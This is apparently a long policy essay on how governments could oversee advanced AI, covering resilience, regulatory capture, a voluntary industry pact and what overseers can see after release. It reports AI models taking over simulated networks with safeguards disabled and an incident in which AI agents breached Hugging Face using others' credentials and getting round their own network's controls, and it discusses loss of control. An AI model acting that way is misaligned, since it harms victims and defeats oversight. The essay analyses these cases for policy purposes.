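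Even a well-designed FINRA for AI would cover only part of what the third view requires. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which could include a cheap, two-year-old model that runs a hospital's dosing software. The body he proposes would work with developers on critical vulnerabilities found after release, but someone else would have to find out what was happening in the hospital.

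### Automated oversight

Software could let both companies and overseers do more checks with the same staff. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier expect AI to take over many of the tasks that make regulation expensive for companies, such as preparing reports and checking whether a product meets the rules. Lawmakers could therefore pass a rule now that takes effect only once AI can do most of the work of complying with it. This would particularly help small firms, which cannot spread the cost of a legal department over millions of customers.

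One difficulty is deciding when the condition has been met. A regulated company has an interest in saying compliance software is not ready, while a company selling it has an interest in saying it is. An overseer could settle this by running a trial in which the software and human experts prepare the same filings and independent reviewers compare the errors and costs.

Making compliance cheaper for companies can also create more work for the overseer. If 10,000 hospitals can each produce a 200-page safety report in an afternoon, the overseer has two million pages to check. It would need software of its own to find missing sections, compare claims with test results and identify similar faults in different reports. Illinois has made a small start by requiring developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which makes such checks easier.

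The gain depends on how much work remains for people. Suppose it takes an official 40 hours to review a new medical system and software can do 36 hours of that work. The same staff can then review ten times as many systems. If the software also raises a false alarm in one review out of five, and each takes four hours to resolve, the average staff time per review rises from four hours to 4.8 and the gain falls to a little over eightfold. To increase the gain, the agency would have to reduce the false alarms or give the software some of the remaining four hours of work, since faster software would not save any staff time.

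Repeated tests, searches of logs and comparisons of documents are the easiest checks to scale up, because the overseer can say in advance what counts as a failure. Many legal duties are less definite. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the EU's accuracy standard for high-risk systems describes how to measure accuracy but sets no minimum score. Providers that follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models are likewise expected to choose "appropriate" safeguards and justify their choice. Software can calculate that a dosing system is right 99.7% of the time, but someone still has to decide whether that is accurate enough for a children's ward.

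Investigations of AI agents need people as well as software. A harmful result may come from the model, a tool it used or the way a company set it up, and three firms may hold the relevant records. Software can reconstruct the sequence of events from those records, but an official may first have to compel the firms to hand them over. The official may then have to hear the firms' competing explanations and decide who must pay for the repair.

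AI may become better than officials at many of these judgements, but public authorities also have to answer for their decisions. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) describes how the expertise that makes agencies useful has long made their decisions hard for courts, legislators and the public to understand. American law has responded by requiring agencies to keep records and give reasons, and Caputo argues that these requirements have accumulated until government is both less effective and harder to understand. An agency that used AI to produce a thousand pages of reasons for every decision could easily make this worse. For an order to withdraw a hospital's software, a few pages that an official understands and can defend in court would be more useful.

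The overseer also has to choose whose AI to use. If it checks OpenAI's systems with an OpenAI model, the checker may share those systems' blind spots, and the company could change the checker in its next update. Using models from several developers would help, as would running a fixed version of an open-weight model on the agency's own computers. Officials should also check a random sample of the cases the software passes, because reviewing only the cases it flags would not reveal what it missed.

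## The case for strengthening society's defences

A power company needs to keep intruders off its network and restore power quickly if they break in. It cannot find out who has downloaded a dangerous model, but for most purposes it doesn't need to know. Supporters of the fourth view, resilience, think this defensive work matters more as more people obtain such models, because a well-defended grid is harder for all of them to attack. They would put most new capacity into hospitals, power companies, public health bodies and the people who maintain widely used software. An overseer of models would still be useful, mainly for warning everyone else of coming threats.

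### From a new model to a blackout

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path from an AI system to its harm into five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Restrictions on models act on the first two steps. The paper uses "adaptation" for measures that act on the other three to reduce the expected harm from a given AI system at a given level of diffusion. Among these measures, avoidance makes harmful use less likely, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage when it does.

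One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure. State hackers have already cut off electricity in Ukrainian cities without AI's help. Here is how an attack on a power company might go:

| Step | What happens | What could help | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that can break into industrial networks | Training it to refuse such requests | The developer |
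| Diffusion | Months later, another company publishes a model with the same ability | Delaying publication, or keeping the model on the company's servers | The second developer |
| Use | A terrorist group sets a copy to work on the power company | Avoidance: agreements to prosecute such groups across borders; keeping staff contact details private | Police, diplomats, the power company |
| Initial harm | The model gets in through a contractor's account and shuts down substations | Defence: patching known holes; warnings from other companies under attack; a second person's approval for sensitive access | The power company and its suppliers |
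| Impact | 200,000 homes lose power, and clinics and water pumps stop | Remedy: backup power, rehearsed plans for restarting the grid, compensation | Hospitals, cities, insurers |

AI developers appear only in the first two rows of the table, and a terrorist who has downloaded a copy of a model has already got past the defences in both. The hospital's backup generator works regardless of who the attacker is, and it also helps when a storm cuts the power.

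The effects of the three kinds of adaptation multiply. Suppose a country's power companies face 20 serious attacks a year, 10% succeed, and each success costs $50 million. The expected damage is $100 million a year. Halving the number of attacks, the chance of success and the cost of each success would reduce it to $12.5 million. But if the number of attacks then grew eightfold because more people had capable models, the expected damage would return to $100 million. Defences therefore have to keep improving as long as the number of dangerous holders of capable models keeps growing.

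Car safety is an encouraging precedent, though people had been driving for most of a century before road deaths began to fall. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* points out that the decline began around 1970, even as the number of vehicles kept rising. Seat belts, crumple zones, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving all helped.

### The time to prepare

Toner's adaptation buffer is the time available to strengthen society's defences. She would lengthen it by keeping new models private for longer and by forecasting dangerous capabilities, so that preparation can start earlier. Some developers run trials to measure how much their models help people with the steps of making a bioweapon. If the trials show that models are helping steadily more, public health bodies can start preparing before any model is capable enough to be dangerous.

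For cyberattacks, Toner suggests training companies that run infrastructure, building defensive tools with the best available models, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biological attacks, her list includes screening orders for DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring and developing a universal flu vaccine. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers these only as a sketch.

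Defensive measures take very different amounts of time. A software company can sometimes fix a security flaw in days, and a government can buy masks in months, but researchers have been working on a universal flu vaccine for decades. A half-year buffer is too short to develop one from scratch. But a would-be bioterrorist who downloads a model still has to obtain materials and equipment and learn laboratory skills, so there are more chances to stop him.

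### Resilience and "normal technology"

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make the fullest case for resilience over restriction. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they answer the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers justify extraordinary government action. They identify three features of such action. It tends to be precautionary, restricting people before anyone has demonstrated harm. It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal misuses. And it bypasses normal government processes, for example through an emergency declaration.

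A policy can be extraordinary without having all three marks, but the more of them it has, the stronger its justification should be. Kapoor and Narayanan regard export controls on chips as a modest intervention, and voluntary testing before release as fairly mild. They are much more worried about licences that would let a government decide which models anyone may publish.

The second mark is also a problem for their own position, because a hospital that has to buy generators and hire security staff is not responsible for the danger either. Resilience, as they describe it, imposes no costs on AI companies, and they admit that restrictions are "morally satisfying" because the burden falls mainly on the companies that create the risk. A government could pay for the hospital's defences with a levy on AI developers, but the industry would then be less willing to support resilience.

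Advocates of this approach draw their main evidence from computer security. When worms began to spread across the internet, software makers paid people to report bugs, improved their browsers and operating systems, and got better at patching. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Later, developers created fuzzers, programs that bombard software with unusual inputs until it fails. Fuzzers find bugs on a scale no human could match. Although anyone can download them, they became standard tools for defenders, who can examine their own systems more closely than outsiders can.

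Fuzzers are a loose comparison, however, because someone with skill still has to turn the bug a fuzzer finds into an attack. The latest AI models can plan and carry out the whole attack. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that the earlier transition was rough, with 15-year-olds bringing down leading websites before defenders caught up.

The argument against relying on safeguards inside the model is stronger. *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, notes that a model asked for a persuasive email cannot distinguish marketing from an attempt to steal passwords, because the difference depends on what the sender does with the email. An email filter or a browser that blocks fake websites is better placed to stop the theft. The paper adds that if a country's policy relies on limiting who has the models, one leak of the weights can defeat it.

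By November 2026, they had become more explicit about how much AI might change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI a transformative technology, and expect it to keep improving quickly and powerful models to remain widely available. But they think its effects will be limited more by how quickly people and organisations change than by what it can do. They disagree both with those who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and with those who want to protect existing institutions from change. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

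Slow organisational change makes sudden mass unemployment less likely, but it also makes defence harder. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out that an attacker can use a new model without first reorganising a company around it. A power company defending itself has to find the money, train its staff and test every change to systems that must never stop. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right about how slowly organisations change, defenders will often be slower than attackers.

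### What this asks of the state

Building resilience takes far more people than supervising five developers. Suppose 10,000 hospitals, utilities and other organisations need help, and one adviser can help 20 of them a year. Helping them all within a six-month buffer would take 1,000 advisers, while 100 staff could closely supervise the developers. AI tools might reduce the number of advisers needed, but someone at each organisation would still have to make the changes.

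The government would need to pass laws, provide money, build early warning systems and get information quickly to the people who can use it. Bernardi and colleagues describe this work as a repeating cycle of identifying a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and measuring whether it worked, and they define resilience as society's capacity to keep doing this. They also want outside scrutiny of models before release and a system for reporting incidents, so their approach still depends on someone monitoring developers.

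Britain has a working early-warning system. The AI Security Institute tests new models and then works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses.

Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US federal government is bad at building resilience. They call its record so far underwhelming, and blame "decades of accumulating veto points" and too much procedure. They think this is partly why restricting AI companies looks so attractive, since the president can do it alone, while resilience needs Congress and many agencies to cooperate. This weakens their case, because a restriction that works moderately well may be better than a resilience programme that is never funded.

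The number of systems to defend is also growing. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, find that AI is becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States faster than the country is learning to safeguard it. The power company in the table may soon have to protect its own AI systems as well as defend itself against other people's.

### How long a buffer lasts

The best evidence on timing comes from AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model tries to take over. One range, The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and also completed a second range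 that no model had beaten before. Both networks were small and undefended, and the model started with some access to them.

AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing a much harder range, Zero Energy. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took it over in all 12 runs in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold for "a lot longer".

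The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same results. But people who download an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, then sometime between March and June 2027 anyone with the hardware will be able to run a model that can beat Zero Energy. The best open-weight model AISI has compared, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did not complete AISI's hardest range. A power company that installs updates twice a year waits three months on average for each one, which would use up most of the lag if it is four months.

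The buffers also overlap, so defenders would still be preparing for one capability when the next appeared. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and the next two leading models exceeded that trend. Even at the estimated rate, models would be able to complete tasks roughly two to three times as long by the end of a single buffer as at its start. AISI cautions that its estimates for the best models are rough because it had only six tasks of eight hours or more.

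### What defenders have done with the time

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for Mythos Preview, is the largest known attempt to use a buffer deliberately. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes it as an initiative of more than $100 million. But finding 10,000 vulnerabilities protects nobody until someone fixes them and users install the fixes.

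There is good evidence that software makers are fixing more security vulnerabilities. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, says that large technology firms now fix hundreds in a single update (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, patched more than 1,000 in one month. Horne credits AI with speeding up this work, though the figures do not show how much of it is due to Glasswing. At the start of November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the exploitation of vulnerabilities.

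Three weeks later, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had seen this rise since September. Attackers were combining cheap open models, or illegally resold access to hosted ones, with software designed for testing companies' defences. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new. The NCSC thinks AI let these attackers work faster, more cheaply and more persistently, but gave them no abilities beyond a typical attacker's.

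These reports are compatible if software makers are patching new vulnerabilities at record speed while attackers exploit old ones. If so, another $100 million would probably do more good helping hospitals and utilities install existing fixes than finding more vulnerabilities. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly call Glasswing important but insufficient because schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies remain poorly defended. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, and blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed.

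Whether AI helps defenders more than attackers is still disputed. Kapoor and Narayanan argued in 2025 that better tools for finding vulnerabilities tend to favour defenders. Martin reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A criminal loses little if his AI agent crashes a server, but a power company has to check an agent's changes to its control software before applying them, because a faulty change could cause a blackout.

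### Very fast progress and loss of control

Supporters of resilience accept that it could fail if AI advances too quickly. Toner imagines several new kinds of attack arriving within a few years, along with economic disruption, international crises and possibly a loss of control over superintelligent AI. In that world, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances". Even a single threat could outpace the defences if someone found a way to make already downloaded models much better at hacking. Bernardi and colleagues add that some harm may be permanent even if it goes unchecked only briefly, in which case repeatedly trying responses and measuring the results would not help much.

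Supporters of stronger defences disagree more about AI systems that act against their makers' wishes. Toner leaves that danger out of her argument, whereas Bernardi and colleagues suggest limiting automation in high-stakes decisions, requiring human approval and removing harmful AI systems from positions of power. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a catastrophe caused by such systems the most speculative risk they discuss, and think the defences against human attackers would also work against a misbehaving AI.

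Events in the summer of 2026 give some support to the case for stronger defences. Martin reports that when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and some from Google and Meta, got into real systems during tests, they mostly used basic means such as exposed passwords and other credentials. Ordinary good security would probably have stopped most of these intrusions. But Zero Energy had better security than many real companies, and GPT-6.2 Astra still got through it every time.

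Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that some of their measures could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. These include encouraging open-weight releases, making powerful AI widely available for defence and dividing authority among several regulators. They recommend going ahead cautiously and being ready to change course. A government could later merge its regulators, but it could not take back weights that people had already downloaded.

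## The case for limiting the overseer's powers

An official who can order the withdrawal of ChatGPT has power over a service that more than a billion people use every week. The official might use it to prevent a disaster, but also to punish a company whose chatbot criticises the president or to help a friend's product. Sceptics of a strong central overseer point out that such abuse can do more harm when more people use the system. They would rather rely on existing law, add rules only where it fails, and keep any new overseer's powers narrow.

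### What existing law can do

The libertarian writer Adam Thierer argues for "permissionless innovation", which lets people build and release new technology without asking first. As Winter and Bullock summarise this view, the government would only enforce existing laws and help industry agree on voluntary standards. Those laws cover many harmful uses of AI. Someone who clones a voice to steal money commits fraud, and the family of a patient killed by faulty dosing software can sue the hospital and the software supplier. Courts consider harm after it has happened, so nobody has to predict which models are dangerous.

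Winter and Bullock agree that fear of lawsuits is one of the main things that keep AI companies careful, but doubt that current liability law makes the companies careful enough. Lawsuits, like fines, cannot recover more than a company has or reach the anonymous owner of a downloaded model. They also do little when victims do not know that AI was involved in the harm. A sceptic could accept compulsory insurance for damage beyond a company's means without accepting a regulator that approves models.

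### Rules that are hard to undo

Sceptics also worry that mistakes in early rules will last. Winter and Bullock share this worry and cite a 1992 US law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, DeepSeek released R1. The final training run for its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. Lawmakers would have needed a new bill to change the threshold.

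Rules can also be too strict for decades. Winter and Bullock think that barriers to nuclear power have probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because people breathed pollution from the fuels used instead. A nuclear regulator gets little blame for those deaths compared with what it would get for a meltdown. An AI overseer would have the same reason to be too cautious, since nobody can name the patients a delayed medical model would have saved.

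*The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), by the economist George Stigler, is the classic scholarly argument that regulation protects incumbents. Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation, in part to keep out new competitors. Even a well-meant rule can have this effect. Paperwork that costs $10 million a year takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, and half the revenue of one that earns $20 million. The state laws on frontier AI largely avoid this problem by exempting small firms, but requiring every developer to hold a licence would not.

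TOTM's *You Can’t Export-Control the Future*, from the International Center for Law and Economics, applies this suspicion to AI. It argues that debates about chip and model controls too often conflate national security with protecting incumbents, and it singles out Anthropic's arguments for export controls. It compares AI to malware, which is hard to contain and most dangerous where people use it. It would focus oversight on cloud services, APIs, identity checks and monitoring tools.

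Anthropic may benefit from export controls and still be right about the danger. The centre's alternative also needs some kind of overseer, because if cloud companies have to check their customers and watch for abuse, somebody has to find out whether they do.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly raised similar objections with President Trump in August 2026, when the White House was considering a regulator modelled on FINRA. InternetUA's *Цукерберг у таємній розмові з Трампом виступив проти створення єдиного регулятора ШІ* (2026), which relays a Politico story, reports that he feared the regulator would add bureaucracy and slow American competition in AI. The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026) gives two versions of the call. In one, he objected to the regulator; in the other, he did not ask Trump to drop the plan but argued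 that the people appointed to run the regulator should share Trump's preference for light regulation.

Zuckerberg's company would have been regulated, so his objections are not neutral. But the second version is better evidence for the sceptics, because if the head of a regulated company can advise the president on who should run the regulator, the regulator's independence is in doubt before it is set up.

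### How capture happens

Capture originally meant that a regulator protected established firms from competition. People now use the word for any drift by a regulator toward the firms' interests and away from the public's. Material capture works through rewards, most famously a well-paid job at a firm the official used to oversee, while cultural capture works through sympathy. In a 2013 chapter on the financial crisis, the legal scholar James Kwak argued that regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people who seem similar to them, have higher status or belong to the same social circles.

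A supervisor can become too lenient with a developer without being bribed. One who hopes to work for the developer someday might report a serious failing as a suggestion for improvement. Another might spend two years with the developer's researchers and come to agree with them that a worrying test result is just a quirk of the test.

Discretion makes both kinds of capture harder to detect. If a rule requires ten tests and the company has run nine, anyone with the file can see that the supervisor ignored a violation. If the supervisor has to decide whether the company's precautions are "adequate", a lenient decision looks much like a reasonable one. Supervisors also promise confidentiality so that companies will speak frankly, and few outsiders see the file as a result. This secrecy can hide excessive harshness as well as leniency.

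Close contact adds to the problem by giving officials more time to absorb a company's outlook. The five frontier developers are also the most obvious future employers for supervisors, so annoying even two of them could hurt a supervisor's job prospects. Winter and Bullock note that private pay packages can exceed government salaries by orders of magnitude.

Constantin (2026) reported in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that industry would run the regulator under both models then under consideration. A sceptic worried about regulatory capture might still prefer such a body if it had fewer powers to abuse, but would have little reason to expect it to be more independent of the companies.

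### Political control

An overseer can also come under the control of the politicians above it. During a contract dispute with Anthropic in 2026, the US government took or threatened measures that included shutting the company out of defence supply chains and forcing it to modify a model. Winter and Bullock think the government appeared to be abusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish the company for a lawful negotiating position. They add that one might want a government to be able to take these same actions quickly in a real emergency.

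The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call this kind of intervention "presidential regulation". Ramzanali and Lenhart cite their view that it is less transparent, accountable and stable than regulation under a statute. Their examples are the June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's newest models and White House pressure on OpenAI to limit a release. These cases complicate the sceptics' argument, because the government acted in both without a dedicated AI regulator.

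The small US centre that tests AI models is a different example of political control. The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), belongs to the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, cites two anonymous former officials who said CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry.

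The centre had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems were performing, and in August Congress began asking why. The centre had no permanent leader. Its director had lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the replacement had resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute was running both organisations.

Others think that working more closely with the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, which it needs because its budget is $10 million. This is plausible, since a warning about a dangerous model is more useful if it reaches someone who can make several departments act on it. ABC News reports no case of the White House changing a finding, and two anonymous sources are limited evidence. But while the centre publishes nothing, outsiders have no good way to tell whether its findings have been changed. Britain's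 AI Security Institute is also part of a government department, yet it published its alarming results from the Zero Energy test. The halt in publication therefore seems more worrying than where the centre's bosses work.

### The voluntary pact

The main American alternative to a regulator is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a four-point plan. According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, each company agreed to:

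- adopt "robust internal controls"
- work with an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work
- set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports

The text also says that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. Trump called the pact "morally binding", suggested that about ten people would watch over it and promised to name someone to oversee it. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that he also told reporters the companies would be "policing each other". Rivals have a reason to point out each other's failures, but they cannot see inside each other's systems.

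Londoño (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the pact "in many ways a positive step" but thinks it leaves questions open. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing, or had previously promised, some of what they pledged. They also quote Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, who thinks only strong liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the risks.

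In early November, the administration still had not said how it would monitor the companies. Officials from Trump's AI task force have now met all six companies and set a deadline for appointing auditors, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the deadline as 31 December, with January dates for control standards and board reviews. The companies are therefore due to hire their auditors before the control standards are due.

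Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so she would gain from a requirement to use accredited firms, but the question is fair. Under the pact, as in Illinois, each company hires its own auditor, but the pact carries no fines. A company that publicly promised an audit and never held one might face a claim under existing laws against deceiving consumers, but it would be much harder to prove that its controls were not "robust".

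### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock propose a middle course that they call radical optionality. Governments would learn as much as they can about advanced AI now, and mostly wait to restrict it until they know what restrictions are necessary. They propose this because they think AI could transform the world within ten years, that nobody knows quite how, and that an expert institution takes years to build.

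Supporters of a limited overseer would start by making developers report to the government. A proposed federal rule, since abandoned, would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months. Auditors would later check whether the companies' safety plans were adequate and whether the companies followed them. Whistleblowers would be protected for reporting a serious danger even if nobody had broken a law. Agencies would hire more experts than they currently need, and might keep a reserve of industry specialists for emergencies.

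The "radical" part of Winter and Bullock's proposal is that governments should spend almost any amount on measures that keep their options open, because even a 5% chance of improving such an important transition would justify the money. They do not apply this reasoning to measures that would slow innovation. For restrictions, they suggest rules that take effect only if a specified event occurs. They deliberately leave out any broad expansion of emergency powers, because a government could use those powers to entrench itself.

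This answers some of the sceptics' objections well. A short report does little to protect incumbents, and an official who can only read test results cannot shut down a rival's product. Winter and Bullock would also let agencies update definitions such as "frontier model", so that a cheap model like R1 does not make the law obsolete. But updating definitions gives officials discretion, which the sceptics also dislike. Even expert officials cannot completely avoid the choice between fixed rules that go out of date and flexible rules that are easier to abuse.

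Their answer on political abuse is weaker. They concede that officials with more capacity might regulate too eagerly, and they rely on elected politicians to restrain those officials, including through White House oversight. This does little to reassure critics of the new arrangement at CAISSI, who fear that the White House is the problem.

It is also unclear where the power to restrict AI would come from in an emergency. Winter and Bullock themselves point out that Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023. If it waited for the emergency before giving anyone the power to halt a model, the president would probably use an old law again. Congress would do better to grant a narrow power in advance, with a clear trigger. For example, it could let an agency halt a model for a few days once two independent laboratories had confirmed that the model could carry out a particular kind of attack. Sceptics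 could still object, but this power would be much harder to use against a company for political reasons.

### Safeguards on an overseer

The law should state precisely what can justify an order, because a general reference to "national security" would place almost no limit on officials. It might allow a halt only on evidence that a model is likely to cause specified kinds of severe harm, and forbid officials from considering the opinions the model expresses or the company's other disputes with the government.

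Companies also need a fast appeal, because a small developer could lose all its customers while waiting a year for a judge. The 72-hour emergency order in ARI's blueprint is a good compromise between speed and a fair hearing. A judge deciding whether to extend the order would need access to the test results, including secret ones, and advice from experts who work for neither side.

Bank supervisors commonly charge fees to the banks they oversee, which makes it harder for politicians to underfund the supervisors. Relying on fees is riskier when there are only a few firms to charge. If five developers funded the overseer equally, any one of them could put a fifth of its budget at risk by threatening to move abroad. The treasury could collect the fees instead and guarantee the overseer's budget for several years.

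A fixed term would protect a director from dismissal for an unwelcome finding if the law allowed removal only for misconduct. This protection may not survive a court challenge in the United States, where in 2020 the Supreme Court struck down a similar protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

Publication may therefore be the more dependable safeguard there. A law could require the overseer to publish every order with its reasons within days, and every evaluation within two months, with trade secrets and dangerous details removed. Congress and the press would notice a missed deadline immediately. Even people who want little regulation value openness. Cato Institute's *Cato’s Londoño* criticises an earlier White House testing framework for being unpublished as well as voluntary.

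Wills suggests guarding against capture by assigning supervisors to a different company at least every five years and making them wait several years before they can work for a company they supervised. He also suggests having other organisations review the supervisors' work and assigning someone to argue against the team's conclusions. Five years seems too long for AI, since ChatGPT is only four years old. More frequent moves would give officials less time to learn how each company works, although the overseer could reduce this problem by replacing one or two members of a team at a time. A long wait before joining a developer might also put off the engineers the overseer most needs, unless the overseer paid them for part of that time.

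## What overseers can see after a system is released

Both close supervision and oversight that grows with use depend on officials finding out what AI systems do after release. Supporters of stronger defences expect much of this to stay hidden, and would rather spend the money on protecting hospitals and power companies. Whether officials learn of a problem depends on who notices it first and whether that person or company has to report it.

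### Providers' logs

The provider of a hosted model usually has the most information about its use, and its monitoring can detect an attack that no victim has noticed. In September 2025, Anthropic investigated a Chinese state-sponsored group that was using Claude to spy on 30 organisations. Anthropic shut the operation down, warned the victims and worked with the authorities. An Anthropic manager who described the case at a California hearing in August 2026 estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work (CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026).

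Ordinary mistakes are harder for a provider to find in its logs than spying is, because the provider sees a hospital's requests but not its patients. A hospital can also miss a pattern in its own errors. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that uses a model to summarise hospital stays, write up appointments and draft instructions for patients going home. Each kind of document occasionally has something missing, but too rarely for anyone checking only that kind to notice a pattern. When staff pool the errors, they find that the model drops information whenever the input is too long, and they can fix all three uses at once.

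They suggest that hospitals could pool their findings in a similar way without sharing patients' data, if every hospital logged its use of AI in a standard format. An overseer of medical AI might therefore learn more by requiring a standard log than by reading conversations. But the log would leave out doctors who use a chatbot without telling anyone.

An AI agent's records may be split among several firms, and the agent can cause harm between inspections. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that intermittent oversight does not give regulators the tools to monitor agents effectively or intervene when necessary.

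### Cloud hosts and private copies

When people run open-weight models on rented computers, the cloud company can take over some of the model provider's role. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI while people are using it, and finds that commercial technology for 15 of them is already in use. But they work reliably only if the company running the model cooperates and the user is not too skilled. Ansari rates none of them adequate against a state that runs its own models.

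Cloud companies can fairly easily check identities and keep records for a training run, in which one large customer uses thousands of chips for weeks. Everyday use of a model is harder to monitor because it consists of enormous numbers of small requests, many of them sent by software. A cloud company could realistically check who opens an account and record how much computing power the account uses. But if it rents out bare machines, it may know that the chips are busy without knowing what the model is writing.

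Nobody can monitor a copy on a private computer this way. Gleason, who leads work on cyber and infrastructure resilience at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, told the California hearing about several recent incidents, all involving closed models. That may be because closed models are more capable and more widely used, but it may also be because their makers can monitor them for incidents.

Even the victim of an attack often cannot tell whether an AI model was involved. A witness from the security company Palo Alto Networks expected it to be very difficult to tell which attacks had come from a frontier model. A stolen password works the same way whether a person, Claude or a downloaded model enters it.

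### Identifying agents

A website can rarely tell who is responsible for an agent that visits it. An agent identifier would be a label attached to the agent's requests, and a public registry would link each label to a responsible company, much as a number plate registry links a car to its owner. Hugging Face did not know whose agent had broken into its systems when it disclosed the breach on 16 July 2026. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, OpenAI came forward five days later. A working identifier might have let Hugging Face trace the agent to OpenAI within minutes.

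But the agents got in with other people's credentials, so they probably would not have labelled themselves honestly. OpenAI could have labelled all traffic leaving its network itself, but the agents had found a way around the network's controls. Someone attacking with a private copy would leave the label off. Websites could refuse unlabelled agents, although an agent that controls an ordinary browser can look much like a person.

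Identifiers are therefore most useful for agents that make mistakes without trying to hide. If a shopping agent places the same order a thousand times, the shop can use the identifier to find out whom to contact.

### Users, employees and journalists

Members of the public can report AI incidents to California through the same portal as developers, according to the state Office of Emergency Services' page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. A patient may know about an injury that neither the provider nor the hospital has connected with AI, but the patient may not have made that connection either.

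Employees are better placed to report that a company ignored a warning. California law protects some of them when they take serious concerns to the authorities, but talking to outside researchers is riskier. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI fired three safety employees who had allegedly given confidential information to independent evaluators. One of them said they had been the company's contact for the evaluators reviewing the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies. Whoever is right, the firings will probably make their former colleagues more careful about what they tell outsiders.

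Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely heavily on news reports. They are useful for finding earlier cases of a particular failure, but they don't reliably show how often it happens. A chatbot that insults a celebrity is likely to get an entry, while a wrong dose that a nurse catches in time is not. The number of entries can also rise because more journalists are writing about AI.

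### Who noticed the incidents of 2026

The best-documented incidents of 2026 happened during developers' internal work, and some of the models involved had not yet been released to the public. These incidents should have been easier to spot than harm from a released product, because each developer was watching its own models on its own network.

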